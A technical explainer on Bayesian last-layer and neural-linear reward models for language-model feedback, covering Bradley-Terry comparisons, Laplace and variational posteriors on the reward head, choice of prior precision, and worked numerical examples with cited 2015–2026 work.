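# Bayesian last layers and neural-linear reward models for language-model feedback

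## Reward models, comparisons and the Bayesian last layer

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people like more. Developers build reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models towards qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score well. In early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, much of the interest in this stage of training was in RLHF. Developers now also use other methods, notably reinforcement learning on problems with checkable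 answers, but RLHF still dominates where quality is a matter of style and judgement.

An ordinary reward model outputs a score without indicating how much evidence supports it. A Bayesian last layer adds a margin of error to each score with little extra computation. It puts a probability distribution on the weights of the final layer only and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The main open question about the method is how far to trust that margin when the other layers have no distribution.

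### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data consist of pairs. A labeller (a person, or sometimes a carefully prompted language model) sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which response A beats response B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

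Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. A response has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two rewards are equal, about 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out a derivation of the formula from the economics of choice. It supposes that the labeller perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance, and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the logistic formula follows exactly. The model therefore assumes that labels are noisy. It also assumes that one scale can order all the responses to a prompt, which rules out a population of labellers who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

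Training fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the average cross-entropy loss, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. It depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every response's score changes nothing. As Zeng and colleagues point out, the data don't determine a unique reward function until someone fixes the reward of a reference response. The absolute level of a score therefore means little. This also affects uncertainty estimates, because separately trained models whose scores drift by different constants seem to disagree even when their preferences are identical. For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, adds a penalty that keeps scores centred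 on zero.

Inside the network, each layer produces a vector for every token of the text. The standard design takes the last layer's vector at the final token, usually an end-of-sequence marker, and feeds it to a small linear layer that outputs the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the same recipe and notes that it discards the outputs at all the other tokens. The choice makes sense for a model that processes text from left to right, since only the final position has the whole response behind it. Call that vector the embedding z, everything that produces it the backbone, and the weights of the linear layer the head θ. Then r = θᵀz. For two responses with embedding difference Δ = z(A) − z(B),

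P(A beats B) = σ(θᵀΔ).

With the backbone frozen, this is logistic regression with Δ as the input. Usually, though, the same loss trains the backbone and the head together, most often for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert.

### What developers do with the score

In the reinforcement-learning step, the language model being trained (the policy, π) generates responses and the reward model scores them. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model π_ref. That divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from where they began. Zeng and colleagues give the exact optimum:

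π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Nobody can compute this directly, because it requires a sum over every possible response, so developers approximate it with algorithms such as PPO and GRPO. But the formula shows how much a scoring error matters. If β = 0.1 and the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, that response's weight relative to correctly scored responses rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

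The other common use of a reward model, best-of-n sampling, needs no further training. The language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Errors accumulate here as well, because picking the highest score favours responses that the reward model overrates. If 16 responses are equally good and their scores carry independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score overstates the response's quality by about 1.8 on average. With 100 responses, the average overstatement is about 2.5.

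A preference dataset covers a tiny part of what a language model can write, so the reward model makes large errors on some responses, which makes both uses risky. A single score doesn't show whether it rests on thousands of similar comparisons or on extrapolation from none, and optimisation tends to move the policy away from the responses that labellers saw. The penalty on drift helps, but it grows with distance from the starting model whether or not the reward model has good evidence there. An uncertainty estimate for each score would let developers be cautious where the evidence is thin and show them which comparisons are worth paying for.

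### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

Suppose labellers compare responses A and B 100 times and A wins 50, but they compare C and D only twice and C wins once. For both pairs, the best estimate of the chance that the first response wins the next comparison is 50%, but the reasons for the uncertainty differ. The labels for A and B are effectively a coin toss, and collecting more won't change that. For C and D, there are too few comparisons to tell whether labellers prefer one response.

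The first sort of uncertainty is label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) define in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* as coming from a model's lack of knowledge and reducible with more data.

Bayesian statistics quantifies the difference. It combines a prior, the distribution over an unknown quantity before seeing the data, with the data to get a posterior, the distribution afterwards. If the prior makes every win rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible, then after 50 wins in 100 the posterior puts 95% of its probability between about 0.40 and 0.60. After 1 win in 2, the range is about 0.09 to 0.91. One more win would raise the expected win rate from 0.50 to about 0.505 in the first case and to 0.60 in the second.

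An ordinary reward model gives only a point estimate, a single fitted value with no distribution around it. That estimate is 50% for both pairs, so it doesn't distinguish them. Some methods use a small gap between two scores as their measure of uncertainty, but a small gap may come from a true near-tie or from too little data, and the gap alone can't show which.

### A distribution on the head alone

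The same reasoning applies to the weights of a reward model, but the model's size makes the posterior impractical to compute. For a model with eight billion weights, even a Gaussian posterior, about the simplest that represents how weights vary together, needs a covariance matrix with a row and a column for every weight, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. No computer can store that matrix, let alone invert it. Drawing samples from the posterior instead is also impractical, because each proposed set of weights would need its own run over the training data.

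The head's covariance matrix, by contrast, is small enough to store. A model of that size typically has an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. The backbone needs to run only once over the comparisons, because all later computation uses the stored Δ vectors. For 100,000 comparisons, these vectors take up about 1.6 gigabytes.

A Bayesian last layer uses a point estimate for the backbone and puts a prior on the head's weights, normally a Gaussian centred on zero with precision λ (the inverse of its variance). Conditioning on the comparisons gives a posterior. If that posterior is Gaussian with covariance S, a score has variance zᵀSz and the gap between two scores has variance ΔᵀSΔ. These variances are the method's measures of epistemic uncertainty, while label noise enters separately through σ.

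Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, note that the posterior can be computed exactly when the features are fixed and the outputs are real numbers with Gaussian noise. Wins and losses are class labels, for which the posterior is not exact, so reward models need an approximation. The most common is the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian fitted around the most probable head. This is a minor problem compared with the fact that every variance above takes the embedding as given. The variances reflect uncertainty about which heads fit the comparisons on these features, but not about whether other features would have fitted them equally well.

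### From linear regression to reward models

The mathematics comes from Bayesian linear regression, in which the analyst chooses a feature vector φ for each input, assumes noise of variance s², and obtains a Gaussian posterior in closed form. The predicted variance at a new input is φᵀK⁻¹φ + s², where K is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ/s² over the data. More data does not change s², but each observation adds to K along its own φ, so the first term shrinks in directions where data are plentiful. It stays at its prior value in directions orthogonal to every observed φ.

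In *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015) applied this regression to features learned by a neural network. They were working on Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to a function that is slow to evaluate, for example the best settings for training another network. The standard tool, the Gaussian process, requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of observations. They trained a small network (three hidden layers of about 50 units each) in the normal way, then replaced its output layer with a Bayesian linear regression. The computation then grew only linearly with the number of observations, and with the cube of the number of features. They credited earlier groups, from 2008 onwards, with inference over a last layer.

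Two of Snoek and colleagues' findings bear on reward models. First, a more principled procedure, which accounts for uncertainty in the output weights while training the features, gave similar results but took more computation, so they kept the simpler one. Second, the uncertainty depended heavily on the features. With ReLU activations it could become extremely large, which made the search explore too much, while the bounded tanh function gave realistic values. They also used logistic regression with a Laplace approximation to predict whether a setting was valid at all, and a pairwise reward model needs almost exactly the same method.

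The recipe spread in the following years, including to bandit problems with Riquelme and colleagues in 2018, and soon after to reward learning. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) took 65 features from a network pretrained on pairwise preferences over Atari play and computed a posterior over the reward weights. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed the approach further. Earlier Bayesian methods had to solve a full control problem for each candidate reward function. Brown and colleagues avoided this by using the Bradley-Terry likelihood. They also froze all but the last layer and stored the embeddings of the ranked demonstrations in advance, so a personal laptop could draw 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes. Agents trained on these rewards did as well as or better than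 those of leading methods that learned only a point estimate, though Atari games are very different from open-ended text.

For language models, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied the Laplace approximation to a reward model's head of about 512 parameters after training, without changing the architecture. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same kind of posterior as an alternative to its worst-case treatment of the head. Related work puts the distribution on LoRA adapters, the small low-rank matrices that fine-tuning adds throughout the backbone. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) traces this work to two 2024 papers, one of which used the uncertainty to limit over-optimisation in best-of-n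 sampling. Adapters let some of the feature weights vary but require more computation than a head.

### Where the backbone comes from

"The backbone is fixed" can describe three quite different arrangements, and the posterior on the head means something different in each.

A developer may freeze a general-purpose language model and fit only the head to the comparisons, as *RewardUQ* does with the Qwen3 models. This avoids using the comparisons twice, because they inform only θ and not the features. The risk is that features learned for predicting text may not capture what labellers care about. In that case, no setting of the head will be right, even if the posterior becomes very narrow.

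The frozen backbone may instead come from an existing reward model. *RewardUQ* also uses the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, versions of Qwen3 already trained further on about 26 million preference pairs, and finds that a Bayesian head does markedly better on these. New comparisons again update only the head, so the variance does not include any uncertainty about the features that remained after the earlier training, or any mismatch between the preferences of the earlier labellers and the new ones.

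In the remaining arrangement, the developer fine-tunes the backbone on the same comparisons that later determine the head's posterior. This is the closest to ordinary reward-model training, and also to what Snoek and colleagues did in 2015. Fine-tuning uses the labels to change the features until winners and losers separate along the fitted head, and the posterior calculation then uses the same labels again, as if the features had been fixed in advance. A comparison that the backbone has partly memorised therefore looks like strong evidence for the head, and the resulting variance can be too small even on responses much like the training data.

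## Computing the posterior on frozen embeddings

The posterior is easiest to compute when the backbone was not trained on the comparisons. Its embeddings are then ordinary numerical inputs, and fitting a Bayesian head to them is Bayesian logistic regression, a method that long predates language models.

### The calculation in order

1. Run the backbone over every response, together with its prompt, and store the embedding z.
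2. For each comparison of A with B, store Δ = z(A) − z(B) and a label y, which is 1 if A won and 0 if B won.
3. Find the head θ that minimises J(θ) = −Σ [y log σ(θᵀΔ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θᵀΔ))] + (λ/2)‖θ‖².
4. At that θ, compute the margin m = θᵀΔ and the weight w = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) for every comparison, and add up H = Σ w ΔΔᵀ + λI.
5. Factorise H as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular (the Cholesky factorisation).
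6. For a new pair, solve Lu = Δ for u. The squared length of u equals ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, the posterior variance of the margin.

The sum in J is the negative log-probability of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model. The penalty is the negative log-density of a Gaussian prior with precision λ, up to a constant. The minimiser of J is therefore the MAP estimate, the head with the highest posterior density.

Steps 4 to 6 are the Laplace approximation, which *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains in general form. J is roughly quadratic near its minimum, and only the curvature term remains because the slope there is zero. Exponentiating the negative of that quadratic gives a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate with covariance H⁻¹. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) also starts from the Bradley-Terry likelihood and adds the Laplace step after ordinary training,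 but applies it to LoRA weights.

The weight w is the variance of a single win-or-loss label. It is largest, at 0.25, when the model predicts even odds and falls to 0.018 at a margin of 4, so a comparison whose outcome the model predicts confidently adds almost nothing to H.

Papers define H differently. Here H includes λI. In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), H is the curvature of the likelihood alone and the covariance is (H + λI)⁻¹. Combining H from one convention with the covariance formula from the other counts the prior twice or leaves it out.

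### Sixteen comparisons and two features

Suppose the embedding has only two features and λ = 1. The first feature measures how directly a response answers the question, and the second measures how much humour it contains. Labellers make 16 comparisons. In each, response A is one unit more direct than response B and equally humorous, so Δ = (1, 0). A wins 12 of them.

Setting the derivative of J with respect to θ₁ to zero gives

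12 − 16σ(θ₁) − θ₁ = 0.

Newton's method, in which each step is the slope divided by the curvature, moves θ₁ from 0 to 0.80 to 0.836 in two steps and then hardly changes it. The resulting estimate, θ₁ ≈ 0.84, corresponds to a win rate of 70%. Without the prior, the estimate would be log 3 ≈ 1.10, which reproduces the observed 75% exactly.

At the solution, w = 0.211 for every comparison, so the first diagonal entry of H is 16 × 0.211 + 1 = 4.37, and the standard deviation of θ₁ is 1/√4.37 ≈ 0.48. The comparisons contain no information about humour, so θ₂ keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

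### What has a closed form

As in the linear regression described earlier, numerical ratings with Gaussian noise of variance s² would need no search for the mode. The covariance is K⁻¹, with K = Σ zzᵀ/s² + λI, and the posterior mean is K⁻¹ Σ zy/s², where y is now the rating. K doesn't depend on the ratings, so a developer could compute the uncertainty that a set of ratings will leave before collecting any of them.

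With comparisons, θ has no formula and has to be found by the search, after which a formula gives the covariance. The covariance also depends on which responses won, because w depends on θ. If A had won all 16 comparisons, θ₁ would be 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.61, larger than the 0.48 after 12 wins, although the 16 values of Δ are the same. Winning all 16 would show that directness helps, but would leave more uncertainty about how much it helps than winning 12.

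J is convex, so its minimum is easy to find, and any λ above zero makes that minimum unique. Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge that a Laplace approximation describes only one peak of the posterior. This is a limitation for a deep network, but the head's posterior has only one peak. H is also always positive definite, so its inverse is a valid covariance matrix. The curvature matrix of a whole network may be indefinite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* gives this and the matrix's size as reasons for computing the exact matrix on the head alone.

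The search has to reach the minimum of J, because the derivation of the Gaussian drops the slope of J, which is zero only there. A head that stopped training after one pass through the data may not have reached it. With the Δ vectors in memory, there is little reason to stop early.

The remaining error comes from approximating a slightly skewed posterior with a Gaussian. This error is small in the example. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives θ₁ a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.49, while the Gaussian approximation gives 0.84 and 0.48. The error can be much larger when one side wins nearly every comparison.

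### Averaging the win probability

For a new pair, the posterior gives the margin a mean m and a variance v = ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ. Simply computing σ(m) ignores v. The Bayesian prediction averages σ over all the plausible margins, and that integral has no exact formula. The usual shortcut is the probit approximation:

P(A beats B) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

It works because the logistic curve closely resembles Φ, the cumulative normal curve, once the horizontal axis is rescaled so that their slopes match at zero. The average of Φ over a Gaussian has an exact formula, and converting back to the logistic scale gives the expression above. Uncertainty pulls the predicted probability towards 50% but doesn't change which response is favoured.

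| New pair Δ | Mean margin | Standard deviation | σ(mean margin) | Averaged win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 2) | 0.84 | 2.06 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

When Δ = (1, 2), response A is one unit more direct and two units funnier. An ordinary reward model predicts 70% for this pair, the same as for (1, 0), even though no labeller has compared responses that differ in humour. The approximate formula gives an averaged prediction of 62.5%, close to the 62.2% from numerical integration.

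Daxberger and colleagues compared ways of computing this average on image classifiers and found that the probit formula gave the best balance of accuracy and computation for a last layer. Drawing random heads and averaging their predictions was sometimes better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but took more computation.

Choosing which comparison to collect next requires both m and v, because the averaged probability alone doesn't determine the variance. A margin of 0.51 with almost no variance would also give 63%.

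### Comparisons identify only differences

Suppose two responses have embeddings (1, 3) and (0, 3), so both are very funny and the first is more direct. The variance of a single reward is zᵀH⁻¹z, so the standard deviations are √(0.23 + 9) ≈ 3.04 for the first and √9 = 3.00 for the second. Both rewards are very uncertain, but the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.48, because the embeddings differ by (1, 0) and directness is the one feature the labellers tested.

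The difference can be much less uncertain than either reward because both rewards are uncertain for the same reason. The value of humour is unknown, but both responses have the same amount of it. The rewards' covariance is 9, so the variance of the difference is 9.23 + 9 − 2 × 9 = 0.23. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) applies a similar Bayesian preference model to choosing between language models. To compute a win probability, it divides the difference in scores by a standard deviation calculated from both variances minus twice the covariance, plus label noise.

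It is easy to leave out the covariance, particularly with software that returns a reward and an error bar for each response. Treating the two errors as independent would give the difference a standard deviation of 4.27, which is nine times too large. *RewardUQ* gets its bounds on a win probability by comparing the top of one reward interval with the bottom of the other. Its intervals for a Bayesian head extend half a standard deviation on each side, which would give bounds of 10% and 98% in the example. Applying half a standard deviation on each side of the difference itself gives 65% and 75%.

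This matters more for real embeddings than for the toy one. Two responses to the same prompt share whatever part of the embedding reflects the prompt alone, and subtraction removes it. Since labellers compare responses to the same prompt, no amount of data will shrink the posterior along a direction that only the prompt affects. The error bar on a single reward may therefore consist mostly of prior variance along such directions, which is irrelevant to which response is better. It's safer to compute the reward variance for z − z_ref, where z_ref is the embedding of a reference response to the same prompt. For several candidates, ZH⁻¹Zᵀ gives all the variances and covariances at once, where the rows of Z are the candidates' embeddings.

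The same ambiguity is starker without embeddings. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) gives every text its own free score and computes the Laplace approximation from the second derivatives of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change that likelihood, so its curvature in that direction is zero, and the matrix of second derivatives has no inverse until a prior or a fixed reference score removes the ambiguity.

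Free scores also need many comparisons per item. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts a public leaderboard, which has 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, with a typical reward dataset, which has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears once. One comparison can't determine two separate scores. A reward model avoids this problem because all responses share one θ, so a comparison between two responses is evidence about every other pair whose Δ points in a similar direction. The features limit how well that evidence carries over.

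### Time and memory at 4,096 dimensions

The eight-billion-weight model from before has r = 4,096 features, and N = 100,000 comparisons contain 200,000 responses. If a prompt and response together average 500 tokens, and the backbone does about two operations per weight per token, embedding everything takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Hardware that sustains 200 trillion operations a second would need a little over two hours.

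The remaining computation is tiny by comparison. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) report in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that a Bayesian last layer takes O(r³ + Nr²) time and O(r²) memory. Here the Nr² term, adding up H, is about 1.7 trillion multiplications and as many additions, which take a third of a second at a modest 10 trillion operations a second. The r³ term, the factorisation, is about 23 billion operations and takes a few milliseconds. Newton's method repeats both at each step, so the whole fit should take seconds.

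Memory isn't a problem either. H is a sum over comparisons, so a program can build it from batches of Δ without loading them all at once. A small λ can make H nearly singular, so double precision is sensible for the factorisation. At that precision, H takes up 134 megabytes.

For each new pair, step 6 takes about 17 million operations, around a thousandth of what the backbone needs for one token. Daxberger and colleagues found that a last-layer Laplace approximation added negligible time on their image models, while the other Bayesian methods they tested all added considerably more.

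*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) lists further advantages, including stable training and results that other researchers can reproduce without large hardware. It also notes that a language model already produces embeddings as it generates text, so scoring them requires no extra pass. This is true only if the reward model's backbone is also the model that wrote the response.

### Dropping the weights

When comparisons arrive one at a time, each new label moves θ, each move of θ changes every w, and H needs rebuilding from scratch. Without the weights, a developer could simply add the new ΔΔᵀ to a running total and correct the inverse with about r² operations. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, do this in the practical version of their method, and *RewardUQ* follows them. The matrix becomes

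V = Σ ΔΔᵀ + λI.

In the example, the first entry of V is 16 + 1 = 17, and the standard deviation of θ₁ falls from 0.48 to 0.24. The labellers would need to make about 76 comparisons, instead of 16, to justify that figure. Since w never exceeds 0.25, V gives every comparison at least four times the weight it should have, and 22 times where the model predicts a margin of 3.

Das and colleagues have a theoretical defence. Let κ be the largest value that 1/w can take. Then H is at least as large as Σ ΔΔᵀ/κ + λI, meaning that it gives no direction a larger variance, so a worst-case guarantee still holds with an extra factor of √κ. This is enough to prove that an algorithm learns at a certain rate. But they note that κ can grow exponentially with the norm of θ, and a bound with an unknown and possibly enormous factor is no use as an error bar.

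Rescaling the standard deviations afterwards doesn't fix this. Doubling them all would restore that of θ₁ to 0.48, but it would also raise that of θ₂ from 1, which was already correct, to 2. Dropping the weights overstates the information in the data but leaves the prior unchanged, so it distorts the relative uncertainty of familiar and unfamiliar directions. The result may still rank candidate comparisons sensibly when all the weights are similar, and Das and colleagues need V only for ranking.

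One better way to save time is to replace every w with its maximum, 0.25. The resulting matrix is just as fast to update and gives 0.45 in the example. It still understates the variance, though not by much unless margins are large. Another is to rebuild H properly after each batch of labels, which takes a third of a second at this size. Human labellers are slower than that, so the argument from computing time looks weak for a single linear head.

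Standard software may make a milder version of the same approximation. The default in Daxberger and colleagues' library is a Kronecker factorisation, which stores the curvature as a product of two smaller matrices. For a head with one output, this amounts to giving all the comparisons their average weight. The library can also keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, but they advise against this because it did much worse in their tests. The problem is clear when features are correlated. Suppose the 16 comparisons all had Δ = (1, 1). They provide no information about a new pair with Δ = (1, −1), so its standard deviation should remain the prior's, 1.41, but the diagonal version gives 0.69. The full matrix is practical for 4,096 features, so there's no reason to use either shortcut.

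### Choosing λ

In directions with no data, the posterior standard deviation is 1/√λ, so λ should be chosen more carefully than a penalty strength usually is.

One approach is to maximise the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, which is the probability of the observed labels after averaging over the prior. The Laplace approximation to its logarithm is

log evidence ≈ −J(θ) + (r/2) log λ − ½ log det H,

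with θ at the minimum of J for that λ. A very small λ lets the head fit the labels closely, but it also spreads the prior over a vast range of heads, most of which predict the labels badly, and the (r/2) log λ term charges for this. Daxberger and colleagues prefer the evidence to the alternatives because it needs no validation data, and their library uses it by default.

The alternative is to hold out some comparisons, fit the head for several values of λ, and keep the value with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the held-out labels. *RewardUQ* chooses λ from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 using held-out data. The split should be by prompt, so that near-copies of a training pair don't end up in the held-out set.

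The example shows the limits of both. The log evidence is −10.19 at λ = 1, −10.25 at λ = 2 and −10.26 at λ = ½. It peaks very close to 1, but the peak is so flat that the 16 comparisons give almost no basis for choosing among these values. All of the information about λ comes from the first feature, because the second contributes nothing to the evidence. Yet the choice of λ sets the standard deviation of θ₂, which is 0.71 at λ = 2 and 1.41 at λ = ½. Using one λ for every feature assumes that untested weights are about as large as tested ones.

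Held-out labels wouldn't be enough to choose λ even if some of them involved humour. For the pair with Δ = (1, 2), the averaged win probability is 0.62 at λ = 2 and 0.61 at λ = ½, because the smaller λ raises both the estimated margin and its uncertainty. The standard deviation of that margin nearly doubles, from 1.48 to 2.88. A value of λ that predicts labels well can therefore still give a poor standard deviation, and most applications use the standard deviation.

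### A mean loss with a summed H

Deep-learning software usually minimises the mean loss over the comparisons, while the formula for H uses a sum. Minimising the mean loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² gives the same θ as minimising the summed loss plus (nλ/2)‖θ‖², where n is the number of comparisons. The matching curvature matrix is therefore Σ w ΔΔᵀ + nλI. Using λI instead combines the mean from one prior with the variance from another.

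With 16 comparisons and λ = 1, the mean loss gives θ₁ ≈ 0.20, because the prior is effectively 16 times as strong as intended. Under that prior, the correct posterior standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.25, but the mismatched formula gives 0.45 and 1.00.

*RewardUQ*'s printed equations use a mean loss for the MAP estimate but a sum for H, with the same λ in both. The two therefore imply different prior standard deviations for each weight, and the gap grows with the square root of n, the number of comparisons. With roughly 62,000 comparisons in the main training set and λ = 0.01, the equations shrink the head using a prior standard deviation of 0.04 but compute its uncertainty using one of 10. Tuning an overall multiplier on the error bars can hide some of this mismatch, but no single multiplier is right both for directions with plenty of data and for those with none.

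### Embeddings on the wrong scale

A prior on θ is also a prior on margins. Before any data, the margin of a pair has a standard deviation of ‖Δ‖/√λ, so we can't interpret a value of λ without knowing the scale of the embeddings. If each of 4,096 coordinates typically differs by about 1 between two responses, ‖Δ‖ is about 64. With λ = 1, the prior then implies that in 96% of pairs the better response wins at least 95% of the time. Human preference labels are much less consistent than that. A prior standard deviation of 2 for the margin would need λ ≈ 1,000.

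*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* assumes embeddings between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality", since they can always be rescaled. That is fair for its theory, but with a fixed λ, rescaling changes the posterior, because multiplying the embeddings by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c².

Uneven scales cause a subtler problem. Suppose someone records humour in units a tenth the size, so that the pair with Δ = (1, 2) becomes (1, 20). The responses and labels are the same, but the averaged win probability drops from 0.63 to 0.52. If a few coordinates of a real embedding are much larger than the rest, they will dominate the variance in the same way, even if they are unrelated to quality.

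The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation over the training data, use the same divisors for new responses, and only then choose λ. This is still a modelling decision, because it assumes that typical variation in each feature matters about equally. Subtracting each feature's mean does not change Δ, but it does change the error bar on a single reward, which is another reason not to rely on that error bar.

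### Nearly separable data

Sometimes one head ranks every training pair correctly, which can happen even if the labels are random. Thomas Cover showed that, more likely than not, some linear rule through the origin fits random labels perfectly when there are fewer than twice as many comparisons as features. With 4,096 features, that threshold is 8,192 comparisons, and many specialised preference datasets are smaller.

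On such data the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows, so only the prior limits the size of θ. Das and colleagues use an example of this in a proof. Every sampled comparison has the same Δ and response A always wins, so the fitted head points along Δ and has the maximum length they allow. This head gets an unsampled comparison wrong.

The Laplace approximation is also inaccurate here. Suppose A wins all 16 of the earlier comparisons with Δ = (1, 0), and the prior is weakened to λ = 0.01. The estimate of θ₁ is then 5.64. At that margin w is only 0.0035, so the 16 comparisons together add just 0.056 to H, and the standard deviation is 3.88. This Gaussian puts 7% of its probability on directness being a disadvantage, even though A won every comparison. The exact posterior gives that almost no probability, and its mean is about 10, far above the Laplace estimate. With the original 12 wins, the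 same change of prior only moves the estimate from 0.84 to 1.09 and its standard deviation from 0.48 to 0.58.

The Gaussian is unreliable if most of the weights are below 0.01, which means the model predicts most training labels with more than 99% confidence. A stronger prior helps, and so does projecting the embeddings onto a few hundred leading directions before fitting the head. Another option is to drop the Gaussian and sample from the head's exact posterior, as Brown and colleagues did for Atari. Sampling is harder with 4,096 parameters than with a few dozen, but each step needs only the stored Δ vectors, not another pass through the backbone.

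## Training the features and a variational last layer together

A Laplace fit begins after the backbone is trained, so its uncertainty does not affect the features. The alternative is to learn the backbone and a distribution over the head with a single loss. The best-known version is the variational Bayesian last layer, which Harrison and colleagues proposed in 2024 for numerical ratings and class labels. Preference comparisons need a separate formula, which is easy to derive in the same way.

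### One loss for the backbone and the head

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, here the Gaussians q(θ) = N(μ, S), and searches for the member closest to the posterior. It relies on an inequality that holds for every q:

log p(labels) ≥ E_q[log p(labels | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The gap between the two sides is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the true posterior. With fixed features, raising the right-hand side therefore brings q closer to the posterior. Both sides also depend on the features, so the same gradient steps can adjust the backbone's weights along with μ and S, though training still gives a single setting of the backbone's weights.

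For a numerical rating y with Gaussian noise of variance s², the first term on the right has an exact form:

E_q[log p(y | θ)] = log N(y; μᵀz, s²) − zᵀSz/(2s²).

The first part measures how well the average head fits the rating, and the second is a penalty on the variance of the score. With a Gaussian prior of precision λ, the divergence is

KL = ½(λ‖μ‖² + λ tr S − log det S) + constant.

Here tr S is the sum of the head weights' variances. Variance only makes the data term worse, so without the log-determinant the best S would be zero. With fixed features, the optimum is S⁻¹ = Σ zzᵀ/s² + λI. This is the matrix K from exact Bayesian regression, so optimizing the bound gives the same posterior as exact inference.

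The data term is a sum over examples, so a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Harrison and colleagues point out that the exact evidence lacks this property, so training on it would need the whole dataset at every step. If the software minimises the mean loss over N examples, the divergence needs a factor of 1/N, for the same reason that λ did in the Laplace fit.

To keep S a valid covariance matrix, they write it as PPᵀ, where P is lower triangular and its diagonal entries are exponentials of free parameters. Then zᵀSz is the squared length of Pᵀz, tr S is the sum of the squared entries of P, and log det S is twice the sum of the logarithms of P's diagonal entries. Computing each takes at most about r² operations, and training never inverts a matrix. With 4,096 features, P has 8.4 million free parameters, about 0.1% of the number of weights in an eight-billion-weight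 model. In their timing test on an image classifier, the extra computation made each batch 5.2% slower.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The older approach is to train a network normally and then fit a Bayesian regression to its features. On six small regression datasets, joint training gave clearly better predictive likelihoods than this approach on two (Power and Yacht) and clearly worse ones on two (Concrete and Wine). On the other two, the difference was within the reported error.

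The image results were also mixed. The table shows the calibration error (the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy) and the cross-entropy loss on test images. CIFAR-10 has ten image classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred.

| Method | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-10 loss | CIFAR-100 calibration error | CIFAR-100 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.183 | 0.107 | 0.941 |
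| Laplace fit on its last layer | 0.010 | 0.133 | 0.210 | 1.048 |
| Variational head on its frozen features | 0.024 | 0.176 | 0.063 | 0.831 |
| Variational head trained jointly | 0.022 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.011 | 0.124 | 0.041 | 0.674 |

Of the last-layer methods, the Laplace fit did best on CIFAR-10 and worst on CIFAR-100, where it nearly doubled the calibration error of the network it started from. A poor choice of prior precision may explain the increase. Joint training was better calibrated than the frozen version on both datasets but had a higher loss on CIFAR-100. Harrison and colleagues also added a distribution over some of the feature weights, which raised the loss on both datasets.

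The test closest to a reward model used OPT-175B, a language model from 2022, to embed film reviews. A variational head then predicted whether each review was positive. When there were few training reviews, this head had a lower loss and calibration error than an ordinary small network. The language model stayed frozen, so only the two linear layers between its embedding and the head were trained jointly with the head.

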